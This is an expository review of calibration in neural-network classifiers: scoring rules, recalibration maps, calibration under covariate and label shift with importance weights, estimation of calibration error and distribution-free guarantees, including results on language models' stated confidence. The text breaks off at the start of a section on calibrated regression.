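# Calibrated Uncertainty from Neural Networks and Its Use in Prediction under Distribution Shift

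## Calibration, distribution shift and importance weights

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a medical image, and outputs a probability for each possible label. It is calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among the cases where it gives a label probability 0.8, about 80% have that label. Neural networks are often not calibrated after ordinary training. A network that is calibrated on one population can also lose calibration on another, which is one of the problems of distribution shift. Importance weights are ratios used to weight data from the first population so that it can represent the second.

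The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29% (23%), a good match, and 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49% (53%), so those forecasts were slightly too low. Calibration is a property of a long run of predictions, not of any single forecast, and it depends on which cases the run includes.

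### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

For a yes-or-no label $Y$ and a model $f$ that outputs the probability of "yes" for an input $X$, calibration means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is useful in practice for making decisions. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best rule is to act only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this threshold follows from the ratio alone when the probabilities are calibrated. Otherwise, someone has to use data to search for a threshold, and search again whenever the ratio changes.

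A more accurate network is not necessarily better calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a five-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. This is partly because a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. Late in one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. Large networks are not always overconfident, however. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which recent architectures, especially those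 without convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

Calibration is also not enough to make a prediction useful. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give the standard example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set that is half dogs and half cats. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help tell the dogs from the cats. It lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated a prediction is on particular outcomes. For a class label, sharp probabilities lie near 0 or 1. For a numerical forecast, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, ask that a 90% interval contain the outcome about 90% of the time (calibration) and be narrow (sharpness).

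Infinitely many calibrated models usually lie between the constant model and the ideal one. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) prove that, for any function $h$ of the input, a model that predicts the true label frequencies given $h(X)$ is calibrated. This model is the best possible classifier if $h$ keeps all the information in the input, and the constant model that predicts 0.5 for every input if $h$ is constant.

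The usual summary of miscalibration is the calibration error, the average gap between $f(X)$ and the true frequency $E[Y \mid f(X)]$. Kumar and colleagues mostly use the root mean square of this gap. The average of $|f(X) - E[Y \mid f(X)]|$ is called the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers usually estimate the ECE by sorting predictions into bins, which can hide part of the error.

### Proper scoring rules and the Brier split

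A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, so hedging and exaggeration both increase the loss on average. Two common examples are log loss and the Brier score. Log loss is $-\log$ of the probability given to the label that occurred, and is the usual training loss for neural classifiers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1.

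The Brier score splits exactly into a part for calibration and a part for sharpness. Suppose a model can output only the values $\hat q_1, \dots, \hat q_K$, that it gives $\hat q_k$ to $n_k$ of $N$ cases, and that a fraction $\bar q_k$ of those cases are positive. Then, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) writes it out,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\hat q_k - \bar q_k)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,\bar q_k(1-\bar q_k).$$

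The left-hand sum is the squared calibration error. The right-hand sum, which many authors call refinement, is small when the model separates the cases into groups that are nearly all positive or nearly all negative.

In the example of dogs and cats, the constant model has calibration term 0 and refinement term 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.25. Suppose a second model outputs 0.9 on half the pictures, of which 80% are dogs, and 0.1 on the other half, of which 20% are dogs. It is overconfident, and its calibration term is 0.1² = 0.01. Its refinement term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its Brier score is 0.17, which is better than the constant model's even though the second model is miscalibrated. Replacing its 0.9 by 0.8 and its 0.1 by 0.2 would reduce the calibration term to 0 and leave the refinement term unchanged. The refinement term contains the true frequencies $\bar q_k$ and not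 the model's outputs, so making the outputs more extreme cannot improve it.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) credits the calibration–refinement form to Sanders in 1963, a related calibration–sharpness form to Murphy in 1973, and the extension to all proper scoring rules to Bröcker in 2009. For log loss, the same split holds with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the squared gap.

### More than two classes

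With three or more classes, the model outputs a vector of probabilities, and "calibrated" has at least three meanings. Top-label calibration requires only that the model's top prediction be right as often as its probability implies, so a top prediction with probability 0.6 should be right 60% of the time. Class-wise calibration, which Kumar and colleagues call "marginal", applies the two-class definition to each class separately. Canonical calibration requires that, among all cases with the same output vector, the class frequencies equal that vector.

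The differences matter when the less likely classes carry the risk. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car's vision system that outputs 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "person", and another that outputs 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "animal". A top-label check treats the two alike, though a driver would not. They also construct a three-class model that passes both weaker tests and fails the canonical one. It outputs six vectors equally often, one to a row below. Each cell gives the model's probability for a class, then an arrow, then the true frequency of that class:

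| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 30% → 20% | 60% → 60% |
| 10% → 0% | 60% → 70% | 30% → 30% |
| 30% → 20% | 10% → 20% | 60% → 60% |
| 30% → 40% | 60% → 50% | 10% → 10% |
| 60% → 70% | 10% → 0% | 30% → 30% |
| 60% → 50% | 30% → 40% | 10% → 10% |

The top class always gets 60% and is right 60% of the time on average. Class 1 gets 10% in the top two rows, where its true frequencies are 20% and 0%, which average to 10%. The same agreement holds for every class and predicted value, but no row has predictions that match the true frequencies of all classes.

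Canonical calibration is desirable but very hard to check. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that distinguishing a canonically calibrated model from one that is far from canonically calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. Most work therefore requires calibration only for the top label or for each class separately. Terminology also varies, and *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) calls the first of these "confidence calibration" and reserves "top-label calibration" for a stricter version that also conditions on which class is predicted.

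### Recalibration maps

Engineers usually correct miscalibration without changing the trained network. They use labelled examples held out from training to fit a recalibration map, a function that turns the network's outputs into better probabilities. Four such maps are standard. Two of them work on the network's logits, the raw scores that the final softmax (or sigmoid, for two classes) converts into probabilities.

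Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, replaces the logit $z$ with $az + b$ and applies the sigmoid, with $a$ and $b$ chosen to minimise log loss. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against applying it directly to probabilities, because the S-shaped logistic curve then pushes values away from the middle, which is the wrong direction for an overconfident model. Converting the probabilities to logits first avoids this.

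Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number $T$. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other map linear in the logits has this property. It also warns that if the network makes no mistakes on the recalibration data, which can easily happen when the set is small, the best-fitting temperature is zero and every prediction becomes a certainty.

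Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the positions and heights of the steps to minimise squared error. It assumes only that a higher output means a higher true frequency. Its lowest and highest steps can be exactly 0 and 1, where a single example with the opposite label makes the log loss infinite, so users often clip the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

Histogram binning fixes the intervals beforehand and outputs the fraction of positive labels in each one. Cases in the same interval get the same output, which reduces sharpness somewhat.

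Guo and colleagues state that such maps work when the training, recalibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

### Source, target and two kinds of shift

In practice that condition often fails. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, distinguish source data, such as data from a research cohort, from target data, such as data from new visitors to a hospital. The source data usually have labels, but the target data may contain only inputs.

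Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict pneumonia using only whether a patient's chest X-ray shows a shadow. Among 1,000 summer patients, 100 have pneumonia. The shadow appears in 80 of them and in 90 of the 900 others. So 80 of the 170 patients with a shadow have pneumonia, and a calibrated model outputs 0.47 for them. In winter the hospital sees 1,000 new patients, of whom 310 have a shadow, but it does not yet have their diagnoses.

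One explanation is an outbreak, which would cause label shift, where the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of flu season, when pneumonia becomes more common but presents the same way. If 300 of the winter patients have pneumonia, the shadow should appear in 240 of them and in 70 of the other 700, which gives the observed 310. The probability of pneumonia given a shadow is then 240/310, or 0.77, so the summer model's 0.47 is far too low.

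Another explanation is that nearby clinics have started referring patients whose X-rays look suspicious. The mix of X-rays has changed, but a patient with a given X-ray is as likely to be ill as before. This is called covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. In this case, 0.47 is still correct, and about 163 of the winter patients have pneumonia instead of 300.

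Both accounts fit the winter X-rays exactly, but knowledge of causes can favour one of them. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. Some changes fit neither account. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes scanners that alter how a tumour looks, and revised guidelines that alter what doctors count as the disease.

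### The importance-weighting identity

Covariate shift can ruin calibration even though the relation between input and label stays the same, because a model usually gives the same probability to different kinds of patient. Suppose a crude model outputs 0.3 for everyone, in a source population where half the patients are over 60. Pneumonia affects 10% of the younger half and 50% of the older half, so the overall rate is 30% and the model is calibrated. In a target population where 80% are over 60, the rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%. The model now underestimates the rate by 12 percentage points, although the risk within each age group has not changed.

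Importance weighting corrects this with source labels alone. Write $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ for the source and target densities of the inputs, and define the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be any loss. Its mean over the target is

$$E_t[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \int \sum_y \ell(f(x),y)\, p_t(y \mid x)\, p_t(x)\, dx.$$

Covariate shift allows $p_s(y \mid x)$ to replace $p_t(y \mid x)$. The definition of the weight allows $w(x)\,p_s(x)$ to replace $p_t(x)$. What remains is a mean over the source:

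$$E_t[\ell(f(X),Y)] = \int \sum_y \ell(f(x),y)\, p_s(y \mid x)\, w(x)\, p_s(x)\, dx = E_s[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

In the example, the younger patients get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the older ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted pneumonia rate in the source is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 50% = 42%, which is the target's true rate.

The second replacement requires overlap, meaning that the source must have patients wherever the target does. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. No weights can make it represent the general population, because it has no women to weight up. For label shift, the same derivation holds with classes in place of inputs, and the weight is $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$.

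Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, apply the identity to recalibration. Because it holds for every candidate map, the map that minimises the weighted log loss or Brier score on source data would also minimise the unweighted loss on the target data if labels were available. This map is only the best in its family, so a two-parameter Platt curve may remain somewhat miscalibrated.

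Even when the weights are right, a few heavily weighted cases can dominate the sample, which then carries less information than its size suggests. Dockès and colleagues predicted smoking among 90,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, training on one age mix and testing on another. Weighting helped a linear model, which could not fit young and old participants at once and so had to fit one group better than the other. It harmed a flexible model that already fitted both, because the weights added only noise. Recalibration maps with one or two parameters are similarly inflexible, so they can also benefit from weighting.

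### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The identity depends on an assumption about target labels, and Afrin and Shihab give a short argument that no method can avoid making one. Suppose every target case has the same input, and its label is true with probability 1/4 in world A and 3/4 in world B. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both worlds, so any procedure must output the same number $q$ in both. Its absolute calibration error is $|q - 1/4|$ in A and $|q - 3/4|$ in B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so one of them is at least 1/4. Choosing $q = 1/2$ attains that bound, and no amount of unlabelled data lowers it.

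Assuming covariate shift lets us distinguish world A from world B only if the source contains the input in question, because the source frequency for that input then also applies to the target. A modest number of target labels would also be enough, since about 5 of twenty would be true in world A and about 15 in world B.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a companion result for accuracy. One can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions, the source data and the target inputs together uniquely specify the target's label distribution given the input. A method that works under one kind of shift can therefore fail under another, as happened with the values 0.47 and 0.77 for the winter patients. Unlabelled data cannot show which kind of shift has occurred, and *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*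 (2019) notes that nobody can verify these assumptions in practice.

Where an assumption is defensible, calibration and importance weighting depend on each other. The densities in $w(x)$ are unknown, but their ratio can be obtained from the odds given by a classifier trained to tell target inputs from source inputs. Dockès and colleagues stress that the classifier's probabilities must be calibrated, not just on the right side of 0.5. If it outputs 0.9 where the true probability is 0.8, the odds are 9 instead of 4, and the weight more than doubles. The weights, in turn, allow a model to be recalibrated for the target using labelled source data. A calibration error in the classifier can therefore cause a calibration error in the recalibrated model.

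## Measuring and guaranteeing a classifier's calibration

### How well calibrated current models are

The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were usually overconfident, but recent ones tend to be underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their top probabilities imply. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent architectures with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that the recent networks were underconfident when the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038.

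Temperature scaling easily corrects this kind of underconfidence, reducing ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. The ranking of architectures also depends on the data. On four medical image datasets, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, whether the designs were old or new.

Many language models are available only through a text interface, so researchers often ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It used 200 private, newly written multiple-choice questions with four options each. They covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that are almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each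 model answered every question three times. The table below shows some of the results. Its last column is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
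| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The volunteer had the lowest ECE but not the lowest Brier score, because the Brier score also rewards sharpness. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% as their baseline, which scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because random guesses are usually wrong and low confidence in wrong answers earns a good Brier score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the baseline, but its confidences were still more informative than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidences were much worse than a constant. The human comparison is weak because it rests on one person who had one minute per question.

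Calibration also varies with difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. In an extreme case, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model for its chances of resolving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average answer was 0.617, but it resolved 9 of them, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the gap between those two averages, so nearly all of the error was overconfidence. The probabilities were still informative, since a randomly chosen resolved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unresolved one about 71% of the time. A recalibration map could lower all the probabilities and keep that ordering.

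*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear function of a language model's internal activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right, even when the model's stated confidence is poorly calibrated. The stated confidence varies along an almost unrelated direction in the activations. In the paper, steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

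### Why bins hide calibration error

The ECE figures for the image classifiers used 15 bins of predictions, and those in the table used 10. The calibration error depends on $E[Y \mid f(X)]$, the true frequency of positive labels for each output. A network's outputs rarely repeat exactly, so there is usually only one label from which to estimate each frequency, and some grouping is hard to avoid. Within a bin, one can compare the average output with the fraction of positive labels.

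Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin contains two equally common outputs, 0.65 and 0.75, whose true rates are 0.55 and 0.85. The average output and the average rate are both 0.70, so the binned error is 0. But each output is wrong by 0.10, so the real calibration error is 0.10, in both the absolute and the root-mean-square version.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only hide error and never add it. Write $Z = f(X)$ for the output and $I$ for a bin. The function $|a-b|^p$ is convex for $p \ge 1$. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The average of $E[Y \mid Z]$ over the bin is $E[Y \mid Z \in I]$, so

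$$\big|E[Z \mid Z \in I] - E[Y \mid Z \in I]\big|^p \;\le\; E\Big[\big|Z - E[Y \mid Z]\big|^p \;\Big|\; Z \in I\Big].$$

Multiplying both sides by the probability of the bin and summing over the bins gives the binned error on the left and the real error on the right. Setting $p = 1$ gives the result for the ECE, and $p = 2$ for the squared error. The same argument shows that splitting a bin into smaller ones never lowers the binned error.

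Binning can hide a large calibration error. For any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one model on the interval from 0 to 1, Kumar and colleagues construct a distribution where the binned error is 0 and the real error is at least 0.49. All the outputs lie very close to 0.5. Within each bin, the labels are all 1 for roughly the lower half of the outputs and all 0 for the upper half, so the bin's average output matches its average label even though each output is wrong by about 0.5.

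They also looked for hidden error in a real network, VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Of 50,000 labelled images, they used 20,000 for Platt scaling, 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of cases, and 25,000 to measure the top-label error. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the root-mean-square error was about 0.02. The measured error rose with more bins, and they conclude that the real error is at least twice the 15-bin estimate. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, although the results for the absolute version of the error were inconclusive.

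### The scaling-binning calibrator

Calibration is hard to check for Platt scaling and temperature scaling because their outputs can take any value in a continuous range, so the same value rarely repeats. Histogram binning avoids this problem by outputting only $B$ different values. Many examples receive each value, so one can compare the value with the labels of those examples.

Histogram binning needs a lot of data because each bin's output is the average of the labels in that bin alone. Estimating such an average to within about $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, so $B$ bins need about $B/\epsilon^2$. A Platt curve has two parameters and uses all the labels to fit them, so about $1/\epsilon^2$ labels are enough to get close to the best such curve.

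The scaling-binning calibrator of Kumar and colleagues combines the two methods. It divides the recalibration data into three parts and works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth function $g$, such as a Platt curve, to the labels in the first part by minimising squared error.
2. Compute $g$ for the cases in the second part, and choose $B$ intervals that contain equal numbers of these values.
3. Compute $g$ for the cases in the third part, and take the average value in each interval. The calibrator outputs this average for every future case whose value of $g$ falls in that interval.

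In step 3, histogram binning would average the labels instead of the fitted values. The fitted values give a much steadier average because they vary little within an interval. Suppose the interval from 0.68 to 0.72 contains ten cases. Their labels are 0s and 1s, so the average label has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/10} = 0.14$. The fitted values all lie within 0.02 of the midpoint, so the standard error of their average is at most $0.02/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.006.

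The advantage grows with the number of bins, $B$. If a bin of width $w_j$ contains a share $p_j$ of $n$ cases, the squared error of its average fitted value is at most about $w_j^2/(np_j)$. Weighted by $p_j$, that contributes at most about $w_j^2/n$ to the total. The widths add up to 1, so the total is at most about $1/n$, however many bins there are. If labels are averaged instead, each bin contributes up to $1/(4n)$, and the total grows in proportion to $B$.

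By the resulting theorem, about $B + 1/\epsilon^2$ cases, up to logarithms, are enough to ensure with high probability that the squared calibration error is at most $\epsilon^2$ plus twice that of the best function in the chosen family. For 100 bins and $\epsilon = 0.05$, $B + 1/\epsilon^2$ is 500, while $B/\epsilon^2$ is 40,000. These numbers leave out constants, so only the comparison is meaningful. The guarantee is relative to the family, so if no Platt curve fits the true frequencies, the averages won't fit them well either. One can at least detect this misfit, because the final model has only $B$ outputs.

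Experiments on neural networks agree with the theory when there are many bins and few labels. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated each CIFAR-10 class separately, using 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class. The class-wise calibration error, which they plot squared, was 35% lower with their method than with histogram binning. For the top label on ImageNet, with the same number of images and bins, it was nearly five times lower. With one or five bins, the two methods did about equally well on ImageNet. For the top label on CIFAR-10, histogram binning did better when there were few bins, so they recommend trying both methods when using few bins. They also reused the same 1,000 images for all three steps, which worked better in practice than splitting them, although the theorem assumes a split.

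In a simulation with 2,000 cases, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 multiplied the squared calibration error of histogram binning by about 3.7, but hardly changed the error of the scaling-binning calibrator.

The Brier score can measure how much sharpness is lost to binning. In the earlier example, the model that outputs 0.65 and 0.75 has a squared calibration error of 0.01 and a refinement term of 0.1875, so its Brier score is 0.1975. Replacing both outputs with 0.70 makes the model perfectly calibrated but raises the refinement term to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score gets worse even though the calibration error is now zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with $B$ bins, this increase shrinks at least as fast as $1/B$. This is a reason to use many bins, and therefore a method that can calibrate many bins with the data available. Among models with a calibration error of at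 most 0.02 on CIFAR-10, their method had a mean squared error 9% lower than histogram binning's.

### Plugin and debiased estimates

A model with finitely many outputs has a measurable calibration error, but the obvious way to measure it is biased upwards. Suppose that the model outputs the value $s$ for $n_s$ of $n$ test cases, and that a fraction $\hat y_s$ of these are positive. The plugin estimate of the squared calibration error is

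$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\,(s - \hat y_s)^2.$$

Even for a perfectly calibrated model, $\hat y_s$ differs from $s$ by chance, and the squared differences can't cancel out. If the model's outputs are all close to 0.5 and each bin has ten test cases, the variance of $\hat y_s$ is about 0.5 × 0.5/10 = 0.025, so the plugin estimate is about 0.025 on average. Its square root is about 0.16, which would look like serious miscalibration.

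The debiased estimate, which meteorologists introduced in 2012, subtracts an estimate of this variance from each term:

$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{n}\left[(s - \hat y_s)^2 - \frac{\hat y_s(1-\hat y_s)}{n_s - 1}\right].$$

If 7 of the 10 cases in a bin are positive, the squared gap is 0.04 and the correction is 0.21/9 = 0.023, which leaves 0.017. If 5 are positive, the squared gap is 0 and the result is −0.028. A single bin can therefore give a negative value, but the average over many samples is 0, which is the correct value for this model.

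Kumar and colleagues show that estimating the true squared error $\mathcal{E}^2$ to within half its value takes about $B/\mathcal{E}^2$ cases with the plugin method and about $\sqrt{B}/\mathcal{E}^2$ with the debiased method, up to logarithmic factors and provided that no bin is too rare. With $B = 100$ bins and $\mathcal{E} = 0.05$, these formulas give 40,000 and 4,000 cases. The plugin method needs more data because each bin adds a bias of about $1/n$, and these biases add up to about $B/n$. After the correction, the remaining errors are random and independent across bins, so they partly cancel and total only about $\sqrt{B}/n$.

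The difference can affect which model an engineer chooses. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the 90% upper confidence bound on the calibration error had to stay below 0.015. The debiased estimate allowed 100 bins, while the plugin estimate allowed only 15, which gave a model with a 13% higher mean squared error. For the ECE, Kumar and colleagues estimate the bias by simulation. This also worked well in their experiments, but they have no proof for it.

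When researchers bin a continuous model's predictions to measure its calibration error, cancellation within bins lowers the estimate and sampling noise raises it. More bins reduce the cancellation but increase the noise, so a measured error that rises with the number of bins is evidence of hidden error only if the estimate corrects for noise. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the noise bias disappears in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. That leaves the binned error, which may still be smaller than the real error.

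A newer method estimates calibration error without bins. It uses the fact that this error equals the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce the model's loss. In the example with outputs 0.65 and 0.75, the best map changes them to 0.55 and 0.85, which lowers the Brier score from 0.1975 to 0.1875. The difference, 0.01, is the squared calibration error. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a flexible recalibration map on part of the test data and measure the improvement on the rest, rotating the parts. An imperfect map achieves only some of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is never above the real error. They also found loss functions that make the method work for absolute calibration error.

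The benchmark for comparing estimators used classifiers whose real calibration error was known. It started with the outputs of 176 trained two-class models. A separate fitted model defined a true frequency for each output, and new labels were drawn from those frequencies. Most methods that fit and measure on the same data, including the usual binned ones, overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the trials. The variants of the new method did so in 13% to 34%. The real errors were small, with a median ECE of 0.012, which helps explain why noise usually had a larger effect than cancellation.

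The new method instead underestimates calibration error. Its typical estimate was 84% of the real absolute error but only 37% of the real squared error. Absolute error is easier to estimate because the fitted map only has to identify whether the true frequency lies above or below the output. Such a lower bound can prove that a model is miscalibrated, but a low value does not prove that it is calibrated.

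### Smooth calibration and distance to calibration

Some of the difficulty comes from the definition of the ECE, which can change abruptly when the outputs barely change. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that outputs 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If it instead outputs 0.49 for the first and 0.51 for the second, it becomes slightly more informative, but its ECE jumps from 0 to 0.49 because the true rates for those outputs are 0 and 1. With binning, the result depends on whether the number of equal-width bins is odd or even. If it is odd, both outputs usually fall in the middle bin and the binned error is 0. If it is even, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error is 0.49.

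One remedy is to limit how sharply a test for miscalibration can distinguish between nearby outputs. The smooth calibration error is

$$\max_w \Big|E\big[w(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))\big]\Big|,$$

where $w$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Without the slope condition, the maximum would be the ECE: one would set $w$ to +1 wherever the true rate is above the output and to −1 wherever it is below. In the example, the outputs are only 0.02 apart, so the two weights can differ by at most 0.02. The smooth calibration error is then ½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049.

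This small number reflects how close the model is to a calibrated one. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines the distance to calibration as the smallest average change in the outputs that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the two-input example, this distance is at most 0.01, because moving both outputs to 0.5 would calibrate the model. For the model with outputs 0.65 and 0.75, it is at most 0.05, while the ECE is 0.10 and the error computed with both outputs in a single bin is 0.

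The distance is a useful standard but is impractical to measure. It depends on which inputs produced each output, as *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) points out, and outputs and labels alone do not reveal this. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), outputs and labels determine the distance only to within a quadratic factor, and the smooth calibration error is essentially the best available approximation. Ignoring constants, a smooth error of 0.01 is compatible with a distance anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* gives an efficient way to compute the smooth error and shows that it and two related measures always stay within such limits, while the ECE and its binned versions do not.

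A model with a low smooth error can still be unsafe to act on. Gopalan and Hu describe the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could lose by treating a model's outputs as true probabilities instead of making the best use of them, when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE, so it is at least 0.24 for the model that outputs 0.49 and 0.51. Someone who acts only on outputs above 0.9 would never act on this model's predictions, although acting on every 0.51 would always be right. The smooth error is useful for judging whether a model is nearly calibrated, and the ECE is useful for bounding what a user might lose by trusting it.

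### Guarantees for any distribution

Guaranteeing a classifier's calibration requires an upper bound on its calibration error. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that Platt scaling and temperature scaling cannot provide such a bound without assumptions about the data's distribution, even with unlimited recalibration data.

The reason is again that continuous outputs do not repeat. Suppose every case has probability 1/2 in one world, while in another each possible output has a fixed label, 0 or 1, assigned at random. If no output occurs twice, samples from the two worlds look alike. An interval that reliably contains the true frequency in the second world must usually reach 0 or 1, and because the samples look alike, it must be wide in the first world too. Platt and temperature scaling are one-to-one maps, so they keep different outputs different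 and the argument still applies. For a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, the allowed error can never fall below 0.2. This is a worst-case limit, so temperature scaling may still be well calibrated on a particular dataset, but its user cannot prove it without further assumptions.

Histogram binning does have such a guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that with $n$ labelled cases and $B$ equally filled bins, every output is within

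$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}$$

of its true frequency, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Solving for $n$ gives the same $B/\epsilon^2$ as before, up to a logarithm, but now with explicit constants. For $\alpha = 0.1$, they suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. The formula then gives errors of at most 0.11, 0.07 and 0.06. More bins would make the predictions sharper and the guarantee weaker.

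Their proof allows the same data to set the bin boundaries and to estimate the frequencies, provided the cases exactly on the boundaries are left out. Once the boundaries are fixed, the remaining cases in each bin behave like fresh independent draws from that part of the distribution. Earlier proofs required separate samples because choosing the boundaries from the data seemed to spoil the independence of the labels.

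With 10 bins, the earlier analysis required about 17,500 cases to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability for a random case. The new analysis requires only 1,500, and on a dataset of credit-card defaults, 500 were enough in practice.

The scaling-binning guarantee compares the calibrator with the best curve in a family. Gupta and Ramdas note that for some distributions every one-to-one curve is badly calibrated, so a calibrator nearly as good as the best one is still badly calibrated. Histogram binning doesn't depend on finding a curve that fits, but it needs more labels than scaling-binning does when a simple curve fits. With either method, the debiased estimate, computed on a fresh labelled sample, can show how well calibrated the finished model is.

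A "distribution-free" guarantee holds for any distribution, provided the recalibration data and the future cases come from the same one. The model from the previous section outputs 0.3 for every patient, so it has only one bin. With 15,000 labelled patients from the source population, the formula guarantees that this output is within about 0.01 of the true rate there. The guarantee does not extend to the older target population, where the same output is 0.12 too low.

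## Calibrated regression

Many networks forecast a number, such as tomorrow's sales, instead of a class. A probabilistic forecast of a number is a distribution, which can be written as a cumulative distribution function $F_x(y)$, the probability that the outcome is at most $y$ given the input $x$. Under this forecast, the outcome has probability $p$ of being at most the $p$-quantile, $F_x^{-1}(p)$.

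### Quantile calibration

A forecaster is quantile-calibrated when

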